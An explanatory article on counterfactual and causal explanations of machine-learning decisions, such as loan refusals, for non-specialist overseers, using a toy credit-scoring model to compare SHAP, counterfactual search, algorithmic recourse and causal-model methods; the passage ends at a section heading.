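# Counterfactual and causal explanations for non-specialist overseers of machine learning decisions

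## What are counterfactual and causal explanations, and who reads them?

A counterfactual explanation of a machine learning decision describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A causal explanation describes what caused the decision, or what would happen if someone changed something in the world. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts now use models that few people could follow line by line. Both kinds of explanation are meant to let a person judge a decision without following the model in that detail. The reader may be the affected person, whom the decision concerns, or an overseer, who must check, approve, supervise or judge what the model decides.

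Take a lender that scores applicants on three features, as the items of input to a model are called, with money counted in thousands:

score = 0.04 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.6 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 2.4 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 4 and one missed payment scores 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the lender refuses her.

The shortest explanation a refused applicant could get is a reason statement, such as "refused because savings were low". Psychologists call this a causal explanation. She learns from it that her savings were a problem, but not what amount is too low or whether her income also mattered.

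She could instead get a feature attribution, a score for each feature's contribution to the output. The best-known method, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. When applied to a model, the rule divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, savings of 12 and 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 2.9. Our applicant scores 1.5 less. In a weighted sum, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between her value and the average, which gives −0.4 for income, −0.8 for savings and −0.3 for the missed payment. She learns that her savings lowered her score the most relative to the average applicant's, but she can't tell what would have got her the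 loan, because the calculation doesn't use the threshold of 2.4.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have brought the applicant's score up to the threshold, such as "with savings of 14 you would have been approved". Ten thousand more in savings adds the 1.0 she was short. Other changes would also be enough, such as an income of 65, or a clean payment record together with savings of 8. A clean record alone would not, because it would raise her score only to 2.0. The explanation gives her a target but doesn't tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.6.

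### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of counterfactual sentences in the 1970s. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, when B holds in the possible worlds most like our own in which A happens. Causation can then be defined in the same terms, so that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology, reports some evidence that people reason this way. In one experiment, participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze followed the path one of the balls would have taken.

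Miller's main lesson for computer scientists was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, so her foil is approval. A manager looking at the same file may instead ask why the lender refused this applicant but approved a similar one, or why it refused her in June after approving her in March. Each of these questions needs a different answer. A contrastive question is also easier to answer than a request for all the causes, since only the differences between the two cases matter. People seldom want all the causes anyway. They pick out one or two, which is why they accept "savings were low" as an explanation.

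*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and that he thinks older theories could handle the contrast if they were. The dispute matters little for the design of explanations, because it is simpler to explain one case against one alternative than to explain a whole model, whether or not Ruben is right.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied the idea to automated decisions about individuals. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They argued that a lender can give such a statement without explaining the model's internal state, which would be hopeless with a lay reader anyway, since even the toy network they trained on law school grades had 941 weights.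 The lender also avoids disclosing trade secrets. In their version, Lewis's nearest world is the smallest change to the input that yields the wanted decision, which can be found by numerical search. They wrote with European data protection law in view, and deliberately did without a causal model of the world because they thought an accurate one is difficult to build and even harder to explain to a lay audience.

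David Martens and Foster Provost had already used a similar method in 2014. They explained why a program put a document in a given class by finding the words whose removal would change the class. Wachter and colleagues knew of that work but thought it applied only to documents. Provost and two co-authors later replied that the method had always been general.

### What an attribution can leave out

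*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) contains the clearest comparison of counterfactuals with SHAP. Under its definition, a set of features explains a decision if resetting them to a reference value, such as the average, changes the decision, and resetting only part of the set never does.

Their first example has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each equal to 1, with 0 as the reference value. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22, and the decision is yes if the score is at least 1. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. A₃ adds 20 points when it is added last and nothing when it is added first. Its average is 10, compared with 6 for each of the others, so it has the largest attribution. Yet A₃ never affects the decision. Without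 it the score is still 2, and every other combination of features also gives the same decision with or without A₃. The decision changes to no only if A₁ and A₂ are both removed.

Computing the attributions for the decision itself instead of the score still doesn't show which removals would change the decision. A₃ then drops to zero and the other two get 0.5 each, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct two more systems that have exactly these attributions and behave differently from the first and from each other. In the second system, removing either A₁ or A₂ is enough to change the decision. In the third, removing A₃ changes it, even though A₃'s attribution is still zero.

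They then trained a model on 70% of 71,938 real loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 23%. For each of four refused loans, SHAP ranked the loan amount first. Two of these loans had the same top-ranked features, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, with only one in common. For one of these loans, the researchers also ran a test that allowed only the loan amount and income to change. At the original threshold, resetting either was enough for approval. At a threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to be reset, but SHAP gave each feature 0.5 at both thresholds.

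The three small systems are built to make SHAP fail, and the lender is simulated, so these examples don't show how often attributions mislead in practice, but there is now little doubt that they can. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes other models in which features that matter score zero and irrelevant ones do not, because the averages include regions of the data that are irrelevant to the case. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses a worked example to show that the sign of a score can also mislead. If the average applicant in the loan model had savings of 2, our applicant's savings of 4 would count in her favour, even though saving more could still get her approved.

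Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not condemn attributions, which were designed to explain scores and can still help a manager who wants to know what moves them. Their own rule also has odd results. If our applicant's savings are reset to the average of 12, she scores 2.2 and is still refused. She is approved only if her income (2.6) or missed payment (2.5) is reset as well. Under this rule, "refused because savings were low" is only part of an explanation, although savings of 14 would have been enough for approval.

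### Flipping the model, getting the loan, repaying it

Much confusion about these explanations comes from mixing up three questions: which change to the input would change the model's decision, which real-life action would lead to a loan being approved, and what causes people to repay.

"Savings of 14" answers only the question about the input. Anyone with access to the system can check it by entering 14 and running the model again. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that this establishes a cause inside the computer system and need not reveal anything about causes outside it.

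An action that would get an affected person a different decision is called recourse. Finding one is harder than finding a counterfactual because changing one feature can change others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her balance, which is enough to qualify. She therefore needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000. Acting on a counterfactual can also fail. If a model predicts higher rice yields at higher altitudes, a farmer might move a paddy uphill, but the temperature would also drop, and the predicted yield may not change.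 Working out these effects requires causal equations for the world in which the person acts. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), methods for finding recourse also tend to assume that the model stays fixed and that nothing changes except through the person's own actions.

Our applicant could get approved without becoming any better able to repay. She could borrow 10 from her brother and keep it in her account for a week, which would bring her score to 2.4. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the prediction changes, from improvement, where the thing predicted changes. In their example, a hospital admits visitors whom a model classifies as free of Covid. Someone with a cough can get in by taking cough drops, but is as infectious as before. If the hospital promises to admit people who follow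 such advice, it commits itself to misclassifying people. If it makes no promise, visitors may spend effort on a step that stops working once the hospital updates its model.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many people act on such advice and the lender retrains its model on the results. Its example of gaming is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In experiments on real and partly synthetic credit data, models that accounted for how each action affects the true outcome gave people less reason to game. The method assumes that the lender knows how the features cause one another and the outcome, which few lenders could confidently claim.

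Which question matters depends on what the reader has to do. König and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. To contest a decision, a person needs all of the model's actual grounds, including unflattering ones. Recourse requires a selection of steps that work in the real world. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention a heart-attack warning that the system would not have issued had the patient been a woman. This is useless as advice, but it may be the most important fact for someone checking whether the system treats men and women properly.

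### The overseers and the affected person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a risk that calls for it. Some overseers correct single outputs as they appear, some track patterns in the outputs over weeks and have the system recalibrated or retrained, and others enforce rules and contracts. One person may hold several of these roles.

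For the loan model, a manager has to decide whether to rely on the system or override it. She may know something that the three features leave out, for example that the missed payment was a bank's error, and she needs to see whether it would have made a difference. It would not, because the applicant would still reach only 2.0. A case reviewer comes in later, usually after a complaint, and decides whether this one refusal stands. A counterfactual is modestly useful here because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, it can guide the reviewer to the data to check. If approval depended on the savings, the reviewer should find out whether 4 was the right figure. A regulator or judge must decide whether the lender's practice is lawful, and one applicant's explanation is weak evidence for that. Wachter and colleagues themselves doubt that explanations of individual decisions can uncover systematic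 bias, and expect large-scale statistical analysis to be the best tool for doing so.

Gaube and colleagues caution that any of these overseers must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and means to act on it. An explanation helps at most with the information, and they find that explainability does not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. Badly designed oversight makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

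Most of these methods were not designed for overseers. Wachter and colleagues started from the perspective of the person affected by a decision, who wants to understand it, contest it or obtain a better one next time, and work on recourse has kept to the last of these aims. An explanation that suits this person may not suit an overseer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much explanations can differ for a single refused loan. Compared with the average borrower, the applicant asked for $16,122 more and earned $9,065 less, and a smaller loan alone would have changed the decision. Compared with the values expected for similar applicants whom the lender approves, the applicant asked for only $123 more but earned $32,568 less, and income became the sole explanation. They consider the average a fair comparison for an investor deciding whether to fund the loan, and similar applicants a better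 one for the borrower.

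## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

A refused loan usually has several counterfactual explanations, so a program needs a rule for choosing between them. Wachter and colleagues choose the smallest change that reaches the wanted decision. Their program looks for it by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's actual data, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version, and y′ is the output she wants. In the loan model, y′ is a score of 2.4. The first term is a penalty for missing this target, and it shrinks to zero as the score gets there. The second term is the distance between the altered data and the actual data. The weight λ determines how much a miss counts compared with the distance.

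Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, except that the program adjusts the model's weights, rather than the data, to reduce the model's errors. Wachter and colleagues could therefore use an ordinary training algorithm, with the weights held fixed. The algorithm starts from random values for x′, changes them step by step in whichever direction lowers the total, and repeats this with a larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so they run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

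### Measuring distance

An extra thousand in savings and an extra missed payment are both changes of 1, but nobody would call them equally large. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income of all applicants. The size of a change is then judged against the usual differences between people. Because extreme values have little effect on medians, a few very rich applicants barely change the result.

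Experiments with law school data showed why the scaling matters. A network predicted students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. With ordinary straight-line distance and no scaling, the program changed the grade average much more than the exam score, because grade averages have a smaller range. For one student, whose race was coded as 0, it lowered the grade average from 3.9 to 2.6 and set race to 2.02, a meaningless value. Scaling corrected the excessive changes to grade averages. To avoid meaningless values for race, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

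For the loan model, suppose that the MAD is 10 for income and 5 for savings. The average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, so at least half of all applicants have none, and the MAD for missed payments will normally be zero. The program can't divide by zero, so someone has to choose a unit instead, and here it is 1. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) points out the same problem with yes-or-no features.

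One unit of income (10) adds 0.4 to the score, one unit of savings (5) adds 0.5, and erasing the missed payment (1) adds 0.6. Our applicant's score is 1.0 too low. To close the gap with the smallest total change, we start with the change that adds the most per unit. In the nearest counterfactual, the missed payment is therefore erased and her savings are 4 higher, at a distance of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. If the missed payment stays, the nearest counterfactual is 10 more in savings, at a distance of 2.0. Income alone would have to rise by 25, at a distance of 2.5.

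Adding up the changes, rather than their squares, also keeps the explanation short. Straight-line distance in the same units would give 5.2 more in income, 3.2 more in savings and 0.78 fewer missed payments, because it treats several small changes as a shorter distance than one large change.

The choice of units also affects the answer. If the unit for missed payments were 0.5, erasing one missed payment would add 2 to the distance before any change to savings, and the nearest counterfactual would be 10 more in savings. The provider therefore has some freedom to choose which explanation the applicant receives.

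The loan model also shows why λ has to keep rising. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when nothing changes, because every improvement adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. Adding 1 to savings, for example, increases the distance by 0.2 and lowers the penalty by only 0.19. With λ = 10, the program erases the missed payment and raises savings to 7, which gives a score of 2.3. With λ = 100, it raises savings to 7.9 and the score to 2.39. The score always falls short of the threshold by 1/λ, so the lender would still refuse her unless the program aims slightly above it. Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, later named stability as a major concern with this approach in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). For models that are weighted sums, he rewrote the search as a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

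The applicant can't use the nearest counterfactual as advice, because she can't go back and pay on time. But a case reviewer can use it to identify two records to check, the missed payment and the savings, because errors in both could have led to the loan denial.

Wachter and colleagues had this kind of check in mind when they defended their distance measure. Adding up scaled changes amounts to assuming that errors in a file are independent and that small errors are more common than large ones. Under those assumptions, the nearest counterfactual is also the most likely set of errors that would have changed the decision. The scaling is the weak point, because the MAD measures how much applicants differ, which is a poor guide to how often someone mistypes a figure.

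### Only changes that a person can make

Even with the scaled distance, the nearest counterfactual for two of five law students included being white. This is useful to someone checking the model, but the students can't act on it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a tool that considers only changes a person could make. It works for linear classifiers, which, like the loan model, add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. The tool uses integer programming, a technique for finding the best combination of discrete choices.

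The user first lists the permitted changes for each feature. For example, age cannot change, a person can gain a degree but not lose one, and the number of credit cards can change only in whole steps. Each permitted change has a difficulty rating. A solver then looks for the least difficult combination, with at most one change per feature, that raises the score to the threshold. To find further options, the combination of features just used is ruled out and the solver runs again.

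Suppose our applicant's missed payment stays fixed, while income can rise in steps of 5 and savings in steps of 1. With the same distances as before, the solver first returns 10 more in savings (distance 2.0), then 8 more in savings with 5 more in income (2.1), and finally 25 more in income (2.5). It then reports that no other options remain.

Ustun and colleagues use percentiles in their own measure of how hard a change is. For lists of options like this one, they assume that improvement gets harder near the top, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as over six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

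The tool can also prove that a person has no recourse. If our applicant could add at most 5 to her savings and 10 to her income, she would reach only 2.3, and the solver would report that no solution exists. When the search by Wachter and colleagues fails, a solution may still exist, because the search may have got stuck before reaching it.

An experiment on 30,000 credit card customers shows why such a proof is valuable to an overseer. Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly the training discouraged the use of many features. The error rate hardly changed, but as the model used fewer features, more people had no recourse. Among those who did have it, the typical person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted, and suggested recording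 recent defaults instead, since a customer's recent history can change.

The result is only as sensible as the list of permitted changes. In another experiment, the researchers held only a person's age and number of dependents constant. The suggestions for one 28-year-old included reducing the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which is the same problem our applicant had. They even included increasing the number made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

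The method needs the model's weights, and population data to calculate the costs. For more complicated models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation near the person's data. This may find useful actions, but it can't prove that none exist.

### Several options at once

A person may be unable to make the one change that a program suggests, even if most people could. Wachter and colleagues proposed offering several counterfactuals, taken from different starting points of the search, but these can turn out nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a whole set at once and rewards variety. It minimises

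average penalty + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

The program computes diversity from the distances between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, the diversity is 1 − k², where k = 1/(1 + distance) and the distance is the average over the features. Two identical counterfactuals have a distance of 0, so k is 1 and the diversity is 0. In the loan model, savings of 14 and savings of 15 give a diversity of only 0.12, whereas savings of 14 and an income of 65 give 0.84. For larger sets, the diversity is the determinant of a table containing the k for each pair.

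Mothilal and colleagues also changed the penalty. Many models output a number between 0 and 1 and approve anyone above 0.5. With a target of 1, a squared penalty keeps pushing the search toward larger changes than approval requires. In DiCE, the penalty drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold. After the search, DiCE also undoes small changes as long as the decision stays the same, so that the person has fewer things to change.

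In tests on four datasets covering income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions changed the decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. On the bail data, most of the ten suggestions from the next best method were duplicates or failed to change the decision. On loan data from Lending Club, DiCE's suggestions were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the other methods, but they were also further from the original data. Mothilal and colleagues accept that no method can maximize both diversity and closeness to the original data.

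These results may not carry over to harder problems. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's suggestions were valid on two credit datasets, but only 68% to 99% were valid on hospital triage data, depending on the setting. DiCE remains a common starting point. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) takes it up in work on diverse explanations.

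DiCE and the original search both use gradients, which are numbers showing how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. A provider can compute them for a neural network. An outside regulator who can only submit cases and read the answers can't get them directly, but can still search by trial and error. The 2026 review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes one such method, CFNOW, which works in two steps. It first finds any altered input that changes the decision, however far from the original, and then brings that input closer to the original.

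### Staying close to real cases

A counterfactual that makes only permitted changes can still describe someone unlike any real person. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a medical counterfactual that changes a patient's height by 3 metres. Limits on each feature would prevent that, but they wouldn't prevent odd combinations of ordinary values, such as a higher degree at a younger age.

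In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) instead look for counterfactuals in the training data that can be reached through regions where data are plentiful. They point out that a low-skilled mortgage applicant may be told to double her salary when she would first need to gain new skills.

Their program links each training record to others close to it, forming a network of small steps. It then lengthens the steps that pass through regions with few records. In one experiment, it multiplied the length of each step by minus the logarithm of the density halfway along, so a step at a density of 0.05 counted as more than four times as long as the same step at 0.5. Users can remove impossible steps, such as growing younger, or steps that a particular person refuses to take, such as a divorce. Finally, the program considers only the records that the model approves with enough confidence and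 that have enough similar cases around them, and picks the one with the shortest route from the person's own record.

Suppose hardly any applicants with an income of 40 have savings of 14, but many with one missed payment have an income of 50 and savings of 10. They too score 2.4. FACE would probably suggest their values to our applicant, although their distance from her is 2.2 rather than 2.0. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that suggesting common combinations is also safer, since a model's predictions tend to be less reliable where its training data contains few similar cases. Someone who follows a suggestion based on a rare combination might get the loan and then default.

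The evidence for FACE is thin. The original experiments used an artificial dataset and two images of a handwritten zero, which the program turned into an eight through other zeros. Nobody tested whether real people could follow the routes. The records along a route belong to different people, so even a route with many records doesn't show that anyone has moved along it. It also doesn't show what else would change if someone did, which is a causal question.

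FACE needs the model's predictions but not its gradients or weights. It also needs the training data, which an outsider seldom has. The case it suggests may be another customer's record. In one widely used implementation, memory use grows with the square of the number of records, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a sample of them. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE with a statistical model of how the features vary together, and measures a route by how improbable the cases along it are.

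### Images

Realistic counterfactuals are much harder to find for images. The smallest change that makes a classifier relabel a photograph is often too slight, and too spread out over the pixels, for anyone to see. Researchers call the result an adversarial example and usually study it as a way of attacking a model. Wachter and colleagues recognised that it is also a counterfactual. They said it explains so little because the usual distance measures favour tiny changes to many pixels, and because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) agrees that changes to so many pixels would make a poor explanation, since people expect an explanation to select a few causes. But a distance measure that favours fewer changes isn't enough, because some attacks alter only a single pixel.

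The usual remedy is to search only among realistic images. A developer first trains a generative model to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The program then varies the code instead of the pixels until the classifier's answer changes. *Latent-CF* (2020) proposes a simple version and compares it with three searches that alter pixels directly, one of which uses the MAD. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a related method that moves the code towards a prototype, a typical example of the target class. These methods generally need the classifier's gradients and enough images to train the generative model.

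A realistic counterfactual image, such as one of a diseased lung, can hide a bad classifier, because the realism may come from the generative model rather than from anything the classifier has learned about disease. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) warns that focusing narrowly on plausibility can lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. He would put faithfulness first, meaning that the explanation should agree with how the model actually behaves. This order is better for an overseer, because an implausible counterfactual may be the clearest sign that the model has learned something strange.

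### Criteria that conflict

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several criteria besides distance. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision, and sparse if it changes few features. It is plausible if the altered data resemble a case that could exist, and actionable if the person could make the change. Mothilal and colleagues measure the validity of a set of counterfactuals as the share of the number requested that are distinct and change the decision.

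The loan model shows how these criteria conflict. Suppose, as before, that many applicants have an income of 50, savings of 10 and one missed payment. Suppose also that many have an income of 40, savings of 8 and a clean record, and that few have either of the other two combinations below.

| Altered data | Distance | Features changed | Actionable? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, savings of 8 | 1.8 | 2 | No | Yes |
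| Savings of 14 | 2.0 | 1 | Yes | Doubtful |
| Income of 50, savings of 10 | 2.2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Income of 65 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes, with a much better job | Doubtful |

All four are valid, since each gives a score of exactly 2.4, but none is best on every criterion. The nearest would require her to change her past, which she cannot do. Savings of 14 is the nearest change she could make, and it involves only one feature, but few people in her position have saved that much. An income of 50 with savings of 10 is realistic and within her power, but it requires two changes and is further from her current situation.

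A program can combine the criteria in one formula, but someone still has to set the weights, and the right weights depend on the reader. For example, the applicant needs an explanation that holds the missed payment fixed, while a reviewer checking her file needs one that lets it change, because the record may be wrong.

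## What does a causal model add?

The searches described so far change some features and leave the rest where they were, although someone who earns more will usually save more too. A structural causal model spells out such links. It is a set of equations, one for each quantity, which give that quantity as the result of its causes and of factors that nobody has recorded. For the loan model, one equation is enough:

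savings = 0.2 × income + u

Other things being equal, a person who earns 10 more has 2 more in savings. The term u covers everything else that affects savings, such as rent, thrift or help from family. The equation works in only one direction. A raise increases savings, but a gift paid into the account doesn't increase the person's salary. Researchers draw this as an arrow from income to savings, and call a drawing of all such arrows a causal graph.

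### Working out one person's case

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a three-step procedure for finding out what would have happened to a particular person. The first step is to infer the unobserved factors from the case. Our applicant has an income of 40, which accounts for savings of 8, but she has only 4, so her u is −4. (The average applicant, with an income of 50 and savings of 12, has a u of 2.) The second step is an intervention, which sets a quantity to a new value regardless of its usual causes. The third step is to recompute everything that depends on that quantity, keeping u at −4.

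If we set her income to 50, her savings become 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6, and she scores 2.0. She would score 1.8 if her savings stayed at 4. Every extra thousand of income adds 0.04 to the score directly and 0.02 through savings. Her original score is 1.0 short, so she needs about 16.7 more income, rather than the 25 she would need if her savings stayed fixed. She would then earn 56.7, have savings of 7.3 and score 2.4.

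The equation changes which action takes the least effort, so a program that uses it would recommend earning more instead of saving more. With the distances used before, 10 in income or 5 in savings counts as one unit of effort. Saving 10 more still takes 2.0 units, because nothing else in the file depends on savings. Raising income enough now takes 1.67 units instead of 2.5.

This kind of counterfactual depends on assumptions about the world that the search by Wachter and colleagues doesn't need. If our applicant saves little because her rent is high, her u will probably still be −4 next year, but it may not be if she has just paid for a new boiler. The equation also leaves out the time a raise takes to put 3.3 in the bank. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that recourse methods should account for how long actions take to produce their effects.

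Unlike a single counterfactual, an equation can also answer many what-if questions. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, follow the philosopher James Woodward in requiring an explanation to state a general relation between changes in the input and changes in the outcome. For instance, someone who learns only that a salary of $35,000 would have been enough can't tell whether years in employment matter only for people on low salaries.

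### Recommending actions

Karimi and colleagues object that a counterfactual explanation describes the result a person needs but not the actions that would produce it. They would have the program search through interventions instead. It runs Pearl's three steps for each possible action, checks whether the lender's model would approve the result, and then picks the successful action that requires the least effort. Only the changes the person makes herself count as effort, not the changes that follow from them.

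They prove that someone who acts on the nearest counterfactual will, in general, end up with the feature values it describes only if nothing else depends on the features she changes. They also prove that the easiest intervention is never harder than acting on the nearest counterfactual. The second result is unsurprising, because the search through interventions already includes that option.

In an experiment on German credit data, a model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual was the same application at age 38. A search through interventions found that he could instead apply a year later for $800 less, which, according to the causal equations, would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort than the nearest counterfactual. For 50 such applicants, actions taken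 from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the best interventions under one type of lending model and 65% more under another. But the researchers fitted linear causal equations to the data and used those same equations to judge which actions would succeed, so the reductions in effort are real only if the equations are right.

A causal model can also represent features that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score that moves when salary or savings do. It can also represent actions that add to what is already happening instead of replacing it. A person who borrows from her family, for example, can keep saving from her salary, and it would be odd to advise her to stop. If our applicant aims for an income of 50 and savings of 10, the most realistic option in the earlier comparison, the raise brings two of the six thousand she needs in extra savings.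 She has to put aside only the other four thousand, and the cost falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

### What no amount of data can guarantee

All these figures depend on the equation for savings. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows that data alone can't establish such an equation. Suppose, in a simplified case, that half of all people end the year with savings, whether or not they get a raise. A raise might make no difference to anyone, or it might reverse everyone's behaviour, so that savers spend and spenders save. A survey would give the same figures in both cases. So would an experiment that handed out raises at random, because half of each group would end up with savings. Yet for someone with no savings, a raise would be useless in the first case and certain to help in the second. To find out which is true, we would have to see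 the same person in the same year both with and without the raise.

The proof uses two models with three features that predict the same results for every possible survey and experiment. Yet for one person, a change in the first feature would have made the third 0 in one model and its largest possible value in the other. So if other features depend on the one a person changes, nobody can in general guarantee her recourse without knowing the true equations, no matter how much data they have or what kind.

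A lender can still make our applicant the narrower promise that it will approve anyone with an income of 56.7, savings of 7.3 and one missed payment, because it can check this by running its model. But it can't know whether a raise of 16.7 will bring her savings to 7.3.

The researchers propose two methods that aim for likely rather than certain success, and both still require the causal graph. One averages over many equations that fit the data, and recommends an action only if the expected result clears the threshold by a safety margin. It assumes that the unobserved factors are added on, as u is, and follow a bell curve. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations, and predicts the average result for people who share the features that the action does not affect. But an average can be wrong for the person asking. With the average u of 2, an applicant with one missed payment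 would be approved at an income of 46.7. At that income, our applicant would have savings of only 5.3 and score 1.8.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, whose true equations they had written themselves. When the lender used a simple weighted model, actions based on straight-line equations fitted to the data succeeded for only 19% of people. Averaging over many equations succeeded for everyone. It required changes averaging 18.0, measured as a percentage of each feature's range, compared with 15.8 for a program that knew the true equations. The group averages succeeded for 94% of people but required larger changes, averaging 23.7. When the lender used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the straight-line equations succeeded for 94%, so the harm done by wrong equations also depends on the lender's model. In every test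 the researchers supplied the correct graph, which real lenders rarely have.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

An overseer who asks whether savings made the difference may mean either of two things. For an approved applicant with high savings, the question is whether the lender would have refused her if her savings had been low. The chance of this is the probability of necessity. For a refused applicant with low savings, the question is whether high savings would have got her approved, and the chance of that is the probability of sufficiency. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants, each with savings of either 4 or 14:

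| Income | Missed payments | Decision with savings of 4 | Decision with savings of 14 | Number who have 4 | Number who have 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Approved | Approved | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 1 | Refused | Approved | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | Refused | Refused | 20 | 10 |

Forty people have savings of 14 and were approved. Ten of them would have been refused with savings of 4, so the probability of necessity is 25%. Forty people have savings of 4 and were refused. Twenty of them would have been approved with savings of 14, so the probability of sufficiency is 50%.

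The lender approves 80% of people with high savings and 20% of those with low savings, but much of this gap exists because people with high savings also tend to have high incomes. Anyone who attributed the whole gap to savings would wrongly calculate 75% for both probabilities. A causal graph shows the analyst which other features to hold constant when comparing the two groups.

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that turns these probabilities into explanations. It needs a causal graph and a record of past inputs and decisions, but no access to the inside of the lender's model. In the paper's example, a refused applicant called Maeve learns that she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan, who was approved, would have had a 53% chance of refusal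 with a worse credit history. These percentages describe people with the same recorded attributes, so they don't show what would have happened to Maeve or Irrfan individually. LEWIS can also compute the same scores for all applicants or any group of them. For recourse, it looks for the easiest action whose probability of sufficiency is above a chosen level.

Galhotra and colleagues don't need the equations either, because the graph and the records often limit what each probability can be. Suppose an analyst can work out only that 70 of the 100 applicants would be approved if everyone had savings of 14. Forty of those 70 already have savings of 14. The other 30 must come from the 50 people with savings of 4, ten of whom are already approved. If those ten would stay approved with higher savings, 20 of the 40 refused people would gain approval, which is 50%. If all ten would lose approval, 30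 of the 40 would gain it, which is 75%. The probability of sufficiency therefore lies between 50% and 75%.

If higher savings never count against anyone, the answer is exactly 50%. Galhotra and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity, and a manager with no training in statistics can judge whether it is reasonable. It is easy to accept for savings but much harder to accept for age.

### Two grounds, each of them enough

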